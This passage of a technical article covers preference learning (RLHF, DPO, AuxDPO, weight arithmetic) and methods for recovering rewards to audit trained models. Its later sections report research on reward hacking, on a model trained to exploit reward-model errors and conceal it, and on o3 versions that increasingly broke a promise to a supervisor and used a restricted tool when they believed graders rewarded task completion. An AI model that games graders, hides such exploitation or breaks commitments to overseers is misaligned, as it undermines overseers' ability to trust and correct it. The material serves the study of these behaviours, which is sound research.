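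The formula is a tool for analysis. For a network with 8 billion weights, F would have 6.4 × 10^19 entries, so nobody computes it in full.

### Rewards that produce the same update

The formula depends on the reward only through E[r ∇log π], a vector with one entry per weight. Gopalan and colleagues prove that two rewards produce the same update exactly when their difference δ satisfies E[δ ∇log π] = 0.

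An offset to the reward for each prompt meets this condition, because the gradients for a prompt average to zero when the probabilities of its responses sum to one. If every probability could be set freely, only these offsets would meet it. In a network with fewer weights than responses, many other changes to the reward also meet it. None of these changes affects the fine-tuned model.

One reward in each such family has a special role. It is the linearised log-ratio times β:

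r̄(x,y) = β ∇log π(y|x) · (θ* − θ_0)

The reward r̄ is the smallest that produces the update, measured by its average square over the reference model's responses. Any other reward with the same update equals r̄ + δ, where E[δ ∇log π] = 0. The average of r̄δ is then β (θ* − θ_0) · E[δ ∇log π], which is zero. So the average square of r̄ + δ is the average square of r̄ plus that of δ, which is lowest when δ is zero.

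Using linear regression to predict the training reward from the gradients would give the same reward. Reading the reward back from a slightly fine-tuned model thus recovers the part that the network could act on, but not the rest, which did not change the weights.

### Three responses and one weight

Gopalan and colleagues give an example of a model with one weight, θ, that assigns three responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each response has a probability of one third. Increasing θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely, so the gradients are 1, −1 and 0. The rewards are 1, 2 and 0.

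The policy gradient is (1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) + 0 × 0)/3 = −1/3. The Fisher matrix is a single number, (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3, and its inverse is 3/2. The update is therefore

θ* − θ_0 = (1/β) × (3/2) × (−1/3) = −1/(2β)

Multiplying it by β and by each gradient gives the reward read back.

| Response | Training reward | Gradient | Reward read back |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Second | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
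| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second response still ranks highest, but the other two have swapped places. The first response's reward was one point higher than the third's in training, but is half a point lower when read back from the model. The swap is unavoidable because the model's single weight can raise the second response only by lowering the first, which always leaves the third between them. The exact log-ratios would give the same order as the linearised ones for any β.

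The reward read back has a quarter of the variance of the training reward. According to the formula, the update depends only on the gap between the first two rewards, so raising the third response's reward from 0 to 100 would not change the update.

### How DPO can make the model worse

DPO faces the same limit on what the model can express, but it makes a different compromise. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO picks the implicit reward, among those the network can express, whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones. DPO weights each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data. In the example, the implicit reward can only be a multiple of (1, −1, 0), up to a constant, so it cannot fit all three comparisons.

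The researchers ran DPO on the example with two datasets. The unbalanced one had 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and five for each of the other pairs. The balanced one had ten for every pair. The table also includes AuxDPO, their modified version of DPO.

| Model | θ | Probabilities of first, second, third | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
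| DPO, unbalanced data | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |
| DPO, balanced data | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO, either dataset | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 1.20 |

With the unbalanced data, DPO made the best response the least likely. In most comparisons the first response beat the third, and the model could fit these only by increasing θ, which lowers the probability of the second. The labels were correct and followed the Bradley-Terry formula, and the optimisation was exact, so neither more data of the same kind nor better training would help.

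If its reward model is accurate, two-stage RLHF can't lower the average reward below the reference model's. Leaving the weights unchanged would earn the reference model's average reward with no KL penalty. The best policy must score at least as well after subtracting its KL penalty, which is never negative.

The two methods nearly agree when both responses in each comparison come from the reference model and the differences in reward are small. DPO's loss is then approximately the squared error that the regression minimises, with the same weighting. The balanced data have the proportions expected from a uniform reference model, and DPO's result of −0.43 is close to the −0.50 that the formula gives for β = 1. Public comparison datasets often contain responses written by other models, and their proportions can be very different from the reference model's.

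### AuxDPO

AuxDPO gives the part of the reward that the network can't express somewhere else to go. For every response in the dataset, it adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward, then trains these numbers together with the weights. The loss for a comparison becomes

−log σ(implicit reward of y_w − implicit reward of y_l + δ_w − δ_l)

A penalty pushes the average of δ ∇log π towards zero, so the added numbers can absorb only differences in reward that wouldn't affect the RLHF update. Without the penalty, they could fit all the human choices and the model would learn nothing. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, for large β and complete data, the best weights under this loss are approximately those that RLHF would reach.

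The method was tested on Llama-3.1-8B with MMLU-Pro, a set of questions on subjects from law to chemistry, each with ten possible answers. The reference model answered 25.4 percent of the questions correctly. The table shows accuracy after training, in percent, and includes IPO and DPOP, two earlier modifications of DPO.

| Training data | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat comparisons | 27.1 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 39.3 |
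| Other MMLU-Pro questions | 46.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

AuxDPO also beat DPO at giving the better response a higher probability, in all twelve combinations of three models, two benchmarks and two kinds of training data. The gains were usually larger when the training data came from a different source than the test. After training on chat comparisons, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 8.2 percent with DPO and rose by 18.4 percent with AuxDPO.

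If a shortage of adjustable weights causes DPO's trouble, AuxDPO should help most when training changes few of them. The researchers report a significant advantage when they trained only the last block of layers or a small LoRA adapter. But AuxDPO also had a clear advantage when they trained all the weights.

The experiments depart from the theory. The proof covers all possible responses, which outnumber the weights, but a dataset has far fewer responses than an 8-billion-weight model has weights. The chat data contained about 340,000 comparisons, so about 680,000 added numbers had to satisfy 8 billion equations. Unless the gradients happen to be linearly dependent, the only exact solution is to set every δ to zero, which is ordinary DPO. The researchers therefore enforced the condition loosely, one small batch at a time, and added a term that keeps δ away from zero. This looser procedure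 may account for part of the improvement by acting as a general safeguard against overfitting. It also raised memory use on most of the processors from about 29 to 82 gibibytes.

### Limits on the reward model

In the one-weight example, the policy, but not the reward model, is too limited. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analyse the other cases in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, and judge each method by true reward minus the KL penalty.

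| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

A weak reward model loses information from the comparisons before the policy is trained, while DPO trains the policy on the comparisons directly. When the policy is weak, RLHF still optimizes it for the highest score, but DPO fits it to the comparisons as closely as possible. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons during training, can't always close this gap, even with a sampling scheme designed to imitate the RLHF objective. If the reward model and the policy are both too weak but can express the same set of rewards, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

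An earlier analysis of simpler models also found that a weak reward model hurts RLHF. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) shows that when a linear reward model can't express the true reward, RLHF's error bound includes a constant term that more comparisons don't reduce. DPO's corresponding term is multiplied by β, so a smaller β reduces it. But a smaller β also increases DPO's error from limited data, which is proportional to the number of policy parameters divided by the product of β and the number of comparisons.

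Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely than the reward model to be too weak. Like Swamy and colleagues, they expect a simple reward to require a more complicated policy.

They prove that this complexity can also make DPO need more data. In a task with two-token responses and d features, only k of which affect the reward of the first token, DPO's squared error shrinks like d/n for n comparisons. A reward model that uses at most k features can achieve (k log d)/n. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, the errors are 1,000/n for DPO and about 69/n for the reward model. However, finding the best k features is computationally hard. The computationally efficient alternative has a proven error of about √((k log d)/n), which is no better than DPO's in the range where the lower bound on DPO's error applies.

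The experiments used GPT-2 with 774 million weights and treated an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. The researchers weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and linear head. RLHF did better with the weak policy and online DPO did better with the weak reward model, as the theory predicts. With both weakened, RLHF did worse. In the weak-policy test, RLHF used the true scorer itself, an advantage that no reward model learned from comparisons would have. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the explicit reward outperformed the implicit one as the data became scarcer.

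### A different condition for equivalence

Yang and colleagues make the equivalence of DPO and RLHF conditional on the optimal policy favouring the human-preferred response. This condition has nothing to do with the number of weights. In an appendix to their paper, from May 2026, they acknowledge that the algebra behind DPO holds without it. They say the remaining difference is that DPO's loss keeps pushing the preferred response up, while RLHF stops at a finite point. But if the labels occur in the proportions given by the Bradley-Terry formula, and the policy can express the optimum, DPO's loss is lowest at the same finite point.

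They estimate that 45.5 percent of pairs in a common chat dataset violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1. The reward shifts the difference in log-probability between the two responses by only 0.20 on average, while the differences under the reference model have a standard deviation of 46.7. With such a wide spread, we would expect about half the pairs to violate the condition if the reference model's probabilities had little to do with quality. Whole-response probabilities depend heavily on length and wording, so the 45.5 percent estimate is weak evidence that the model is misaligned.

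Their method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), subtracts a margin inside the DPO loss so that the preferred response must gain more. It raised the win rate on ArenaHard to 32.6 percent, from 28.9 percent for DPO. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.6 percent for CPO and 25.1 percent for DPO. The difference was larger when the researchers made the reference model worse by training it to imitate rejected responses, using 20 to 40 percent of the data. On AlpacaEval, now with a different judge, DPO then scored between 15.5 and 17.2 percent and CPO between 24.3 and 27.6 percent. CPO therefore seems useful when the reference model is poor. None of these comparisons included two-stage RLHF, so they don't test whether two-stage RLHF is equivalent to DPO.

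### Adding, averaging and scaling updates

In the formula for θ*, the update is proportional to the reward. If one copy of a model trains on r_1 and another on r_2, from the same starting point and with the same β, the sum of their updates is the update for r_1 + r_2, and the average is the update for the average reward. Doubling an update has the same effect as doubling the reward or halving β, and reversing its sign gives the update for −r.

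Researchers were doing this arithmetic on weights before anyone derived the formula. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) calls the parameter update a task vector. Adding several task vectors to the original model produced a single model that performed well on all the tasks. Subtracting one removed a behavior, such as writing toxic text, while performance on other tasks held up. The edited model is the same size as the original, so it takes no extra computation to run, unlike adding log-ratios during decoding. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) lists later uses of subtraction, including reducing social bias and hallucinations.

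Many task vectors come from imitating examples, with no explicit reward. For small changes, the formula still applies if r/β is replaced by the ratio of a response's frequency in the examples to its probability under the reference model, so adding two task vectors adds their ratios.

The formula also indicates when two updates will interfere. Adding the update for r_2 changes the expected value of r_1 by E[r̄_1 r̄_2]/β, where r̄_1 and r̄_2 are the parts of the two rewards that the network can express. Neither update affects the other's expected reward if these parts are uncorrelated, but each lowers the other's expected reward if they are negatively correlated.

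A limited network can make rewards conflict when they otherwise wouldn't. In the one-weight example, suppose a second reward gives one point to the first response and nothing to the others. Its update is +1/(2β), which cancels the earlier update. The combined rewards for the three responses are 2, 2 and 0, so an unrestricted policy would shift probability from the third response to the other two, but the one-weight model doesn't change.

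*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) reaches related conclusions in a simplified setting where a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, learns to detect patterns that distinguish two classes. It proves that adding task vectors works when the tasks are unrelated or aligned, and that subtracting a task vector can remove that task while preserving unrelated or contradictory ones. Adding the vectors of contradictory tasks would fail even in a perfectly linear network, because the tasks' rewards cancel.

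*Rewarded soups* (2023) trains a separate copy of a model on each reward, then averages the weights in whatever proportions a user wants. The aim is a set of Pareto-optimal models, none of which can do better on one reward without doing worse on another. The formula gives a reason to expect this near the reference model, since each average would be the best model for a weighted combination of the rewards, after allowing for the KL penalty. The paper reports that experiments on a range of tasks supported the approach. As with averaged log-ratios, the scale can still be wrong if the training algorithm normalises rewards.

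Weight extrapolation, or ExPO, scales a single update. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) takes the weights before and after preference training and continues in the same direction:

θ_new = θ_1 + α (θ_1 − θ_0)

This multiplies the update by 1 + α, so in theory the result is the optimal model for a penalty of β/(1 + α). The method requires a search for a good α but no further training. For a 7-billion-weight model, the search can run on one processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. The paper reports improvements in publicly available models of various sizes. Extrapolation should help if the original β was too high or if training stopped early. It adds no new information about what people prefer, so a large α can also amplify errors in the original reward.

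### Where the approximation ends

Gopalan and colleagues prove that the errors in the formula become arbitrarily small when β is large enough, but their proof doesn't determine how large β must be for a real network. The one-weight example is simple enough that the formula can be compared with the exact optimum.

| β | Update from the formula | Exact best update |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.050 | −0.053 |
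| 1 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | −5 | −20 |

The formula is off by about 5 percent at β = 10, and at β = 1 it gives only half the best update. The reported DPO results in this example correspond to β = 1, so AuxDPO's answer of −0.50 matches the formula but falls well short of the true optimum. Its average reward is 1.20, compared with 1.42 at the optimum.

Scaling updates has the same problem. Multiplying the best update for β = 10 by ten gives −0.53, about half of what β = 1 requires. Even a model with freely adjustable probabilities departs from the formula at β = 1. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the linearised log-ratios for β = 1 are −0.70, 0.30 and 1.30, while the exact ones are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. The approximation therefore raises the probability of the second response, which should fall slightly.

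Developers often use much smaller values of β. With β = 0.1 and a reward whose standard deviation is 1, the optimal log-ratios would have a standard deviation of around 10 on the reference model's responses if the network could express them. A linear approximation can't describe changes of that size. Training usually stops well before this optimum, so the actual changes are smaller, but then the update may not point in the direction the formula gives.

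Arithmetic on weights can work even when the linear approximation fails. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by taking the weights of fine-tuned models and replacing each network with its linear approximation around the starting point. Adding task vectors then gave significantly lower accuracy than it did with the original networks, so the success of task arithmetic depended partly on nonlinear effects. However, the linearised models were better at subtraction, and they kept more of their single-task accuracy when tasks were combined because the tasks interfered less with each other.

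These nonlinear effects can also do harm. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that interactions between task vectors can produce behavior that one wouldn't expect from their sum. Nonlinear effects may also explain why mixing weights worked less well than mixing token scores in the earlier experiment with Zephyr, since the two methods would agree for a small enough update. Anyone who combines or extrapolates weights therefore has to choose the proportions by testing the resulting model.

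## Recovering a reward to inspect a trained model, 2023 to 2026

Researchers also recover rewards to find out what training taught a model. Outsiders rarely know which reward a developer used, and even the developer can't be sure what the model learned from it. Most studies test their methods on models the researchers trained themselves, so they can compare the recovered reward with a known one.

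The recovered rewards often agree well with the known ones on text like that used to fit them, but they are less dependable on other text. They also describe a model's behavior without showing what produces it. A 2026 experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 model shows how much this second limitation can matter.

### Probes for learned feedback

A language model's activations are the numbers its layers compute while processing text. A probe is a small separate model that predicts a property of the text from these numbers. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues fitted probes to the activations of fine-tuned models and compared the probes' predictions with the feedback used in training.

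In one task, they used PPO to train three models with 70 to 160 million weights to write positive film reviews. The reward for a text was the sum of its words' ratings, divided by five and capped. The ratings came from a public list of words that people had rated from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive).

For the probe, the researchers wrote sets of three sentences that differed in one word, such as "great", "okay" or "awful". They measured how far the activations for the positive and negative words lay from those for the neutral word. They treated this distance as the strength of the learned feedback and gave it a minus sign for negative words. The probe then predicted the signed distance for other words.

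The predictions barely matched the order of the true ratings. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.023, 0.042 and 0.093 for the three models. Only the last differed significantly from zero. The probes were better at telling positive words from negative ones, correctly classifying 76 to 82 percent of positive words and 84 to 92 percent of negative words.

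In two other tasks, the researchers used DPO to make models either more helpful and harmless or more toxic. Probes then distinguished rewarded from unrewarded text with at least 99.8 percent accuracy. This is weak evidence about what fine-tuning taught the models, because the researchers supplied the labels and swapped them for the toxic models. In both tasks, the probe had to separate harmful from harmless text, which may be just as easy from the original model's activations. Running the same probes on the original models would test this, but the baseline in the sentiment task was a probe with random weights.

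Marks and colleagues also switched off activation features that GPT-4 had identified as relevant to writing positive reviews. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. Some of these features therefore contributed slightly to the trained behavior.

### Fitting a separate reward to behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a model's responses instead of its activations. The researcher gives the same prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning, then trains a separate reward model to score the fine-tuned model's responses higher. This resembles fitting a reward to human comparisons, except that the fine-tuned model's response always counts as preferred.

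The result is closely related to the log-ratio. Suppose we draw one response from each model and shuffle the two. By Bayes' rule, the probability that y_1 came from the fine-tuned model is

σ(log-ratio of y_1 − log-ratio of y_2)

In the earlier example, the log-ratio was −0.25 for the guess and 1.10 for the admission of not knowing. If one response came from the original model and the other from the fine-tuned model, the probability that the fine-tuned model produced the admission is σ(1.35), or 0.79. The usual loss for comparisons is lowest when the reward model predicts these probabilities. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the fitted reward therefore equals the log-ratio plus a constant for each prompt. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) derive the same relationship for sets that contain one response from the fine-tuned model and several from the original.

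Anyone with access to both models' probabilities could compute the log-ratio directly. Beigi and colleagues fit a separate network instead, partly because their method needs only responses. It therefore works when a company doesn't release its model's probabilities, provided the earlier model is also available. They also want to see which features of a response raise its score, which is difficult with the log-ratio because it is tied to the probabilities of particular words.

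A separate network might also generalize better to new wording, since Razin and colleagues found that explicit rewards generalized better to paraphrases than implicit ones. But it adds a source of error, because the network may miss part of the difference between the two models or add preferences from its own pretraining.

### Recovering a toxicity reward

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to Pythia models with 70 and 410 million weights. They had trained both with PPO to write less toxic text, so they knew the reward. To recover it, they froze a language model and trained a linear layer on top, penalizing it more for scoring a toxic text above a non-toxic one than for the reverse.

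The recovered rewards classified 500 new sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.2 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5 percent for the larger, while the abstract gives a maximum of 85 percent. However, the training examples were apparently 1,500 sentences from a labelled toxicity dataset, with toxic sentences used in place of the original model's output and non-toxic ones in place of the fine-tuned model's. If so, the accuracy mainly shows that a linear layer can learn to recognise toxicity from labelled examples.

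The recovered rewards also agreed with the labels slightly better than the true reward did, so they must have failed to reproduce some of the true reward's mistakes. Those mistakes are what an auditor would most want to find.

Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward model after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these models classified text about equally well but scored it differently. Some gave toxic text very low scores, while others gave non-toxic text very high ones. Part of this variation comes from the reward's constant and scale, which can't be recovered from behavior. They regard the variety as useful because it offers several plausible interpretations of the same behavior, but it also means good classification doesn't identify a single reward.

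They also tested the recovered rewards by training the original models on them. The smaller model's share of toxic responses fell from 12.4 to 6.2 percent, compared with 6.7 percent when trained on the true reward. The larger model is a weak test, because even training on the true reward lowered its share only from 23.7 to 22.2 percent.

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to narrow the range of possible rewards by concentrating on difficult pairs, which the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Their method, failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning, trains a second part of the reward model on these pairs with a stricter loss.

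They trained four models with 135 to 410 million weights against a public toxicity classifier. For each model, they collected 20,000 pairs of responses, with one response from before training and one from after. They measured how well the recovered reward classified text, and how far its scores were from the classifier's after removing differences in offset and scale. This distance is 0 for a perfect match and would be about 1.4 for unrelated, normally distributed scores. The table gives results for the largest model.

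| Method | Classification (F1) | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, difficult pairs found from the reward's own scores | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Failure-aware, difficult pairs found with toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |

In *Learning from Failures*, the version that was the best classifier was also the furthest from the true reward, according to the reported numbers, although the paper's discussion says it was the closest. The version closest to the true reward needed toxicity labels, which indicate what the reward is about.

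Patel and colleagues prove that the stricter requirements shrink the set of possible rewards. This reduces ambiguity, but helps only if the set still contains the true reward. If the true reward scores two responses almost equally, requiring a large gap between their scores excludes it. This could explain why the second method classified text better but matched the true scores less well.

The recovered rewards were still useful for training. A SmolLM2 model with 360 million weights gave toxic responses about 6 percent of the time after training on a failure-aware reward, compared with 9 percent for an ordinary recovered reward and 4 percent for the true reward.

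### Keeping many possible rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use Bayesian inference to estimate a range of plausible rewards. Their reward is a weighted sum of features taken from a frozen language model. Each weight starts with a normal distribution centered on zero, and each pair of responses then makes some values more plausible and others less so. The method produces an average for each weight, which is the best estimate, and a variance, which shows how uncertain that estimate is.

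The models ranged from Pythia with 70 million weights to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The known reward was again a toxicity classifier in one task, and a public model that scores helpfulness in the other. Recovery improved with model size on toxicity but hardly at all on helpfulness. There, the recovered reward ranked 72.5 percent of pairs correctly for a Llama model with 1 billion weights and 72.9 percent for the one with 8 billion.

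The researchers divided the data into five rounds and used the result of each round as the starting point for the next. The range of plausible rewards narrowed every time. This shows that the data increasingly determined the weights on the chosen features, but the range can become very narrow even if no weighted sum of those features matches the true reward.

The method is also meant to warn auditors about unfamiliar text. The uncertainty in a text's reward had a correlation of 0.989 with the text's distance from the training data. Most of this follows from the formula. If weight i has variance s_i and the text has the value f_i for the corresponding feature, the variance of its reward is

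s_1 f_1² + s_2 f_2² + …

The researchers shifted the features to average zero over the training texts. The sum therefore grows as a text moves away from that average, whether or not the reward is wrong there. It can be used to identify unusual texts, but not errors in the reward on ordinary ones.

The most informative test was to train a model on the recovered rewards. With the reward from the first round, PPO produced repetitive text that lost the topic and broke off abruptly. The text avoided toxic words but didn't give useful answers. The rewards from later rounds avoided this problem and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. In a separate comparison, one round of inference and several rounds gave similar accuracy. Rewards that are similarly accurate at ranking existing responses can therefore have importantly different effects when a model is optimised for them.

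### IR³ and the parts of a reward

Beigi and colleagues carried out the most detailed comparison with known rewards. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on five public reward models, one at a time. For each prompt, they took one response from the fine-tuned model and four from the original. They then trained a network with 98 million weights on 50,000 of these sets to pick out the fine-tuned model's response.

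The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was 0.81 to 0.89. The two rewards ranked the same response higher in 84 to 88 percent of pairs. The top 10 percent of responses under each reward overlapped by 89 to 93 percent.

They also trained new copies of Llama-2-7B on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred these copies to the original fine-tuned models 46 to 49 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Applying DPO directly, with the fine-tuned model's responses as the preferred ones, reproduced the behavior slightly better, so the separate reward network is mainly useful for inspection.

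The researchers inspected it with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a long list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The reward network's last step is linear, so the reward splits into a sum with one term for each active feature. They then looked for features linked to reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting errors in the reward. They flagged every feature that added much more to the reward than usual on a set of responses already labelled as hacked.

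For a reward that favoured long answers, this method identified 22 features. GPT-4o's descriptions of them fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. For a reward that encouraged needless refusals, it found 19 features, including stock refusals, hedging and phrases about safety. The total contribution of the flagged features can also serve as a score for detecting hacked responses. The table shows how often a hacked response scored higher than an ordinary one, where chance is 0.5.

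| Kind of hacking | Training reward's own score | Simple rule, such as length | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial errors in the reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Overlong answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Needless refusals | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Further training that penalized the flagged features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 percent, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8 to 91.2 percent. This is good evidence that the flagged features affected the behavior.

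However, the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against problems nobody has anticipated. The tests also used models trained in one stage on a single reward. A released chat model usually goes through several stages of training, and the recovered reward would combine them all.

### A reward between two unrelated models

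*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used the log-ratio to compare models from different companies. It treated Google's Gemma 2 as the reference model and Meta's Llama 3 as if it were a fine-tuned version of it. The log-ratio then gives a reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, although neither company trained on that reward.

They asked both models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared the probabilities of every one-token answer in the models' shared vocabulary. This exhaustive search avoids the randomness of sampling and can reveal answers that a researcher wouldn't think to test, but it works only for very short answers. Many tokens are only the beginnings of words, so a high score for "Lib" might reflect "Liberty" or something else.

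The raw log-ratio is misleading here because most tokens are extremely unlikely answers. The table illustrates this using invented probabilities, with p for Gemma and q for Llama.

| Token | p | q | Log-ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 0.63 |
| Love | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Meaningless fragment | 10^(−12) | 10^(−7) | 11.51 | 0.0000006 |

The fragment has by far the highest log-ratio, although neither model would ever give it as an answer. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

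½ (p + q) (log q − log p)

A token now scores highly only if at least one model is reasonably likely to use it. Swapping the two models reverses the ranking but does not change the sizes of the scores. The weighted score measures which differences are most visible in the models' answers. It is no longer the reward in the conversion formula, because using it to fine-tune Gemma would not produce Llama.

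To test the weighted score, the researchers trained Gemma to answer such questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". On new questions in the training format, the weighted score and three of the seven alternatives ranked all ten words at the top. In a different format, the weighted score tied for best. The test was easy because the trained model gave only these ten answers.

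The released chat models differed mostly over "Freedom" and "Love". When the researchers compared Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights and Gemma 2 with 2 billion, "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a symbol for bold text. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes. The formatting symbol's last place shows that the log-ratio mixes differences in values with differences in presentation.

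Reward models built on Llama and Gemma showed a similar pattern. Christian and colleagues tested ten leading ones with lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "ability", or communion, such as "family" and "friendship". For questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed.

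These public reward models had different training data, so the researchers also trained their own, using the same data and settings for both families. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the families narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. With 100,000 or more comparisons from another dataset, the gap between Llama and Gemma mostly disappeared. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Two public reward models still showed a clear gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

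This concern applies to inverse reinforcement learning too, because the networks used to recover rewards also start from pretrained models or use their features. Some of the preferences in a recovered reward might therefore come from the auditor's network instead of the model under inspection. Repeating the analysis with networks from several model families would help show whether they do. Beigi and colleagues obtained similar correlations with Llama and Mistral networks, which is reassuring about overall accuracy but does not rule out smaller biases like these.

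### Agreement on the tested prompts

An auditor usually hopes to use a recovered reward to predict what a model will do in new situations, but a good match on the tested prompts doesn't guarantee good predictions. In a well-known example, a video game agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. A reward for reaching the coin and a reward for running right explain its behavior in the training levels equally well. More data from those levels would not distinguish the two, but a single level with the coin elsewhere could.

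The same applies to language models. Patel and colleagues note that their recovered reward is specialised to toxicity and may miss other preferences the model has learned. A reward fitted to harmless conversations might not help predict how a model behaves when it has access to a company's computers. An auditor can add prompts of that kind, but has to guess where two plausible rewards would differ. Even with unlimited prompts, the auditor could not be certain of the training reward, because different rewards can produce the same update in a network with a limited number of weights.

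Toxicity is also a relatively easy target, because it is visible in the text and the researchers knew to look for it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a harder test case, a model that exploits systematic errors in reward models and conceals that it does so. Since this objective is public, researchers can check whether a recovered reward reveals it.

### The reward described and the reward pursued

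Suppose one model tells the truth because its developers want it to, and another tells the truth because it expects a grader to reward honesty. If both give every response the same probability on the tested prompts, their log-ratios are the same, and inverse reinforcement learning would recover a reward for honesty from both. But the second model might start to lie if it came to believe the grader rewarded something else.

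Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a way to tell such models apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. They measure this by changing those beliefs and observing the effect on the model's behavior.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, make two copies of a model. They train one copy on invented articles and other documents that describe graders as rewarding one behavior while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. The documents for the second copy reverse the two preferences. If a copy merely imitated whatever the documents mentioned most, both copies would behave alike, since both sets of documents discuss both behaviors. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive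 Beliefs* (2026), they define the measure as

grader gap = (rate of the behavior when the grader prefers it) − (rate of the behavior when the other authority prefers it)

They didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because capable models may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer.

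They applied the method to versions of o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
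|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An auditor who saw only the late version that broke its promise 9 percent of the time might conclude that training had taught it to keep promises. The other copy came from the same model and broke its promise in most cases. A reward fitted to either copy's behavior would describe that copy fairly well but would not reveal that the behavior depended on what the copy believed about the grader.

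The researchers found a similar trend with neutral choices of coding style. On average across 14 coding tests, the late versions of the model followed the grader's supposed preference more than the early ones did, although the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When two authorities other than the grader conflicted, the gap changed comparatively little, so training had made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

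They checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. They trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy favoured the group it had been trained to please. In another copy, which Redwood Research had trained to exploit errors in rewards, the grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. A Kimi K2.5 model with similar training changed much less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned to exploit errors less thoroughly.

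The measure has limits. Training on the documents may change more in the model than the intended belief. In the early version of o3, training on either set of documents reduced broken promises well below the original rate, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty in general. The size of the gap may also depend on how firmly each copy absorbed the documents. And the method tests only conflicts that a researcher has thought to describe, so it has a coverage problem similar to that of inverse reinforcement learning.

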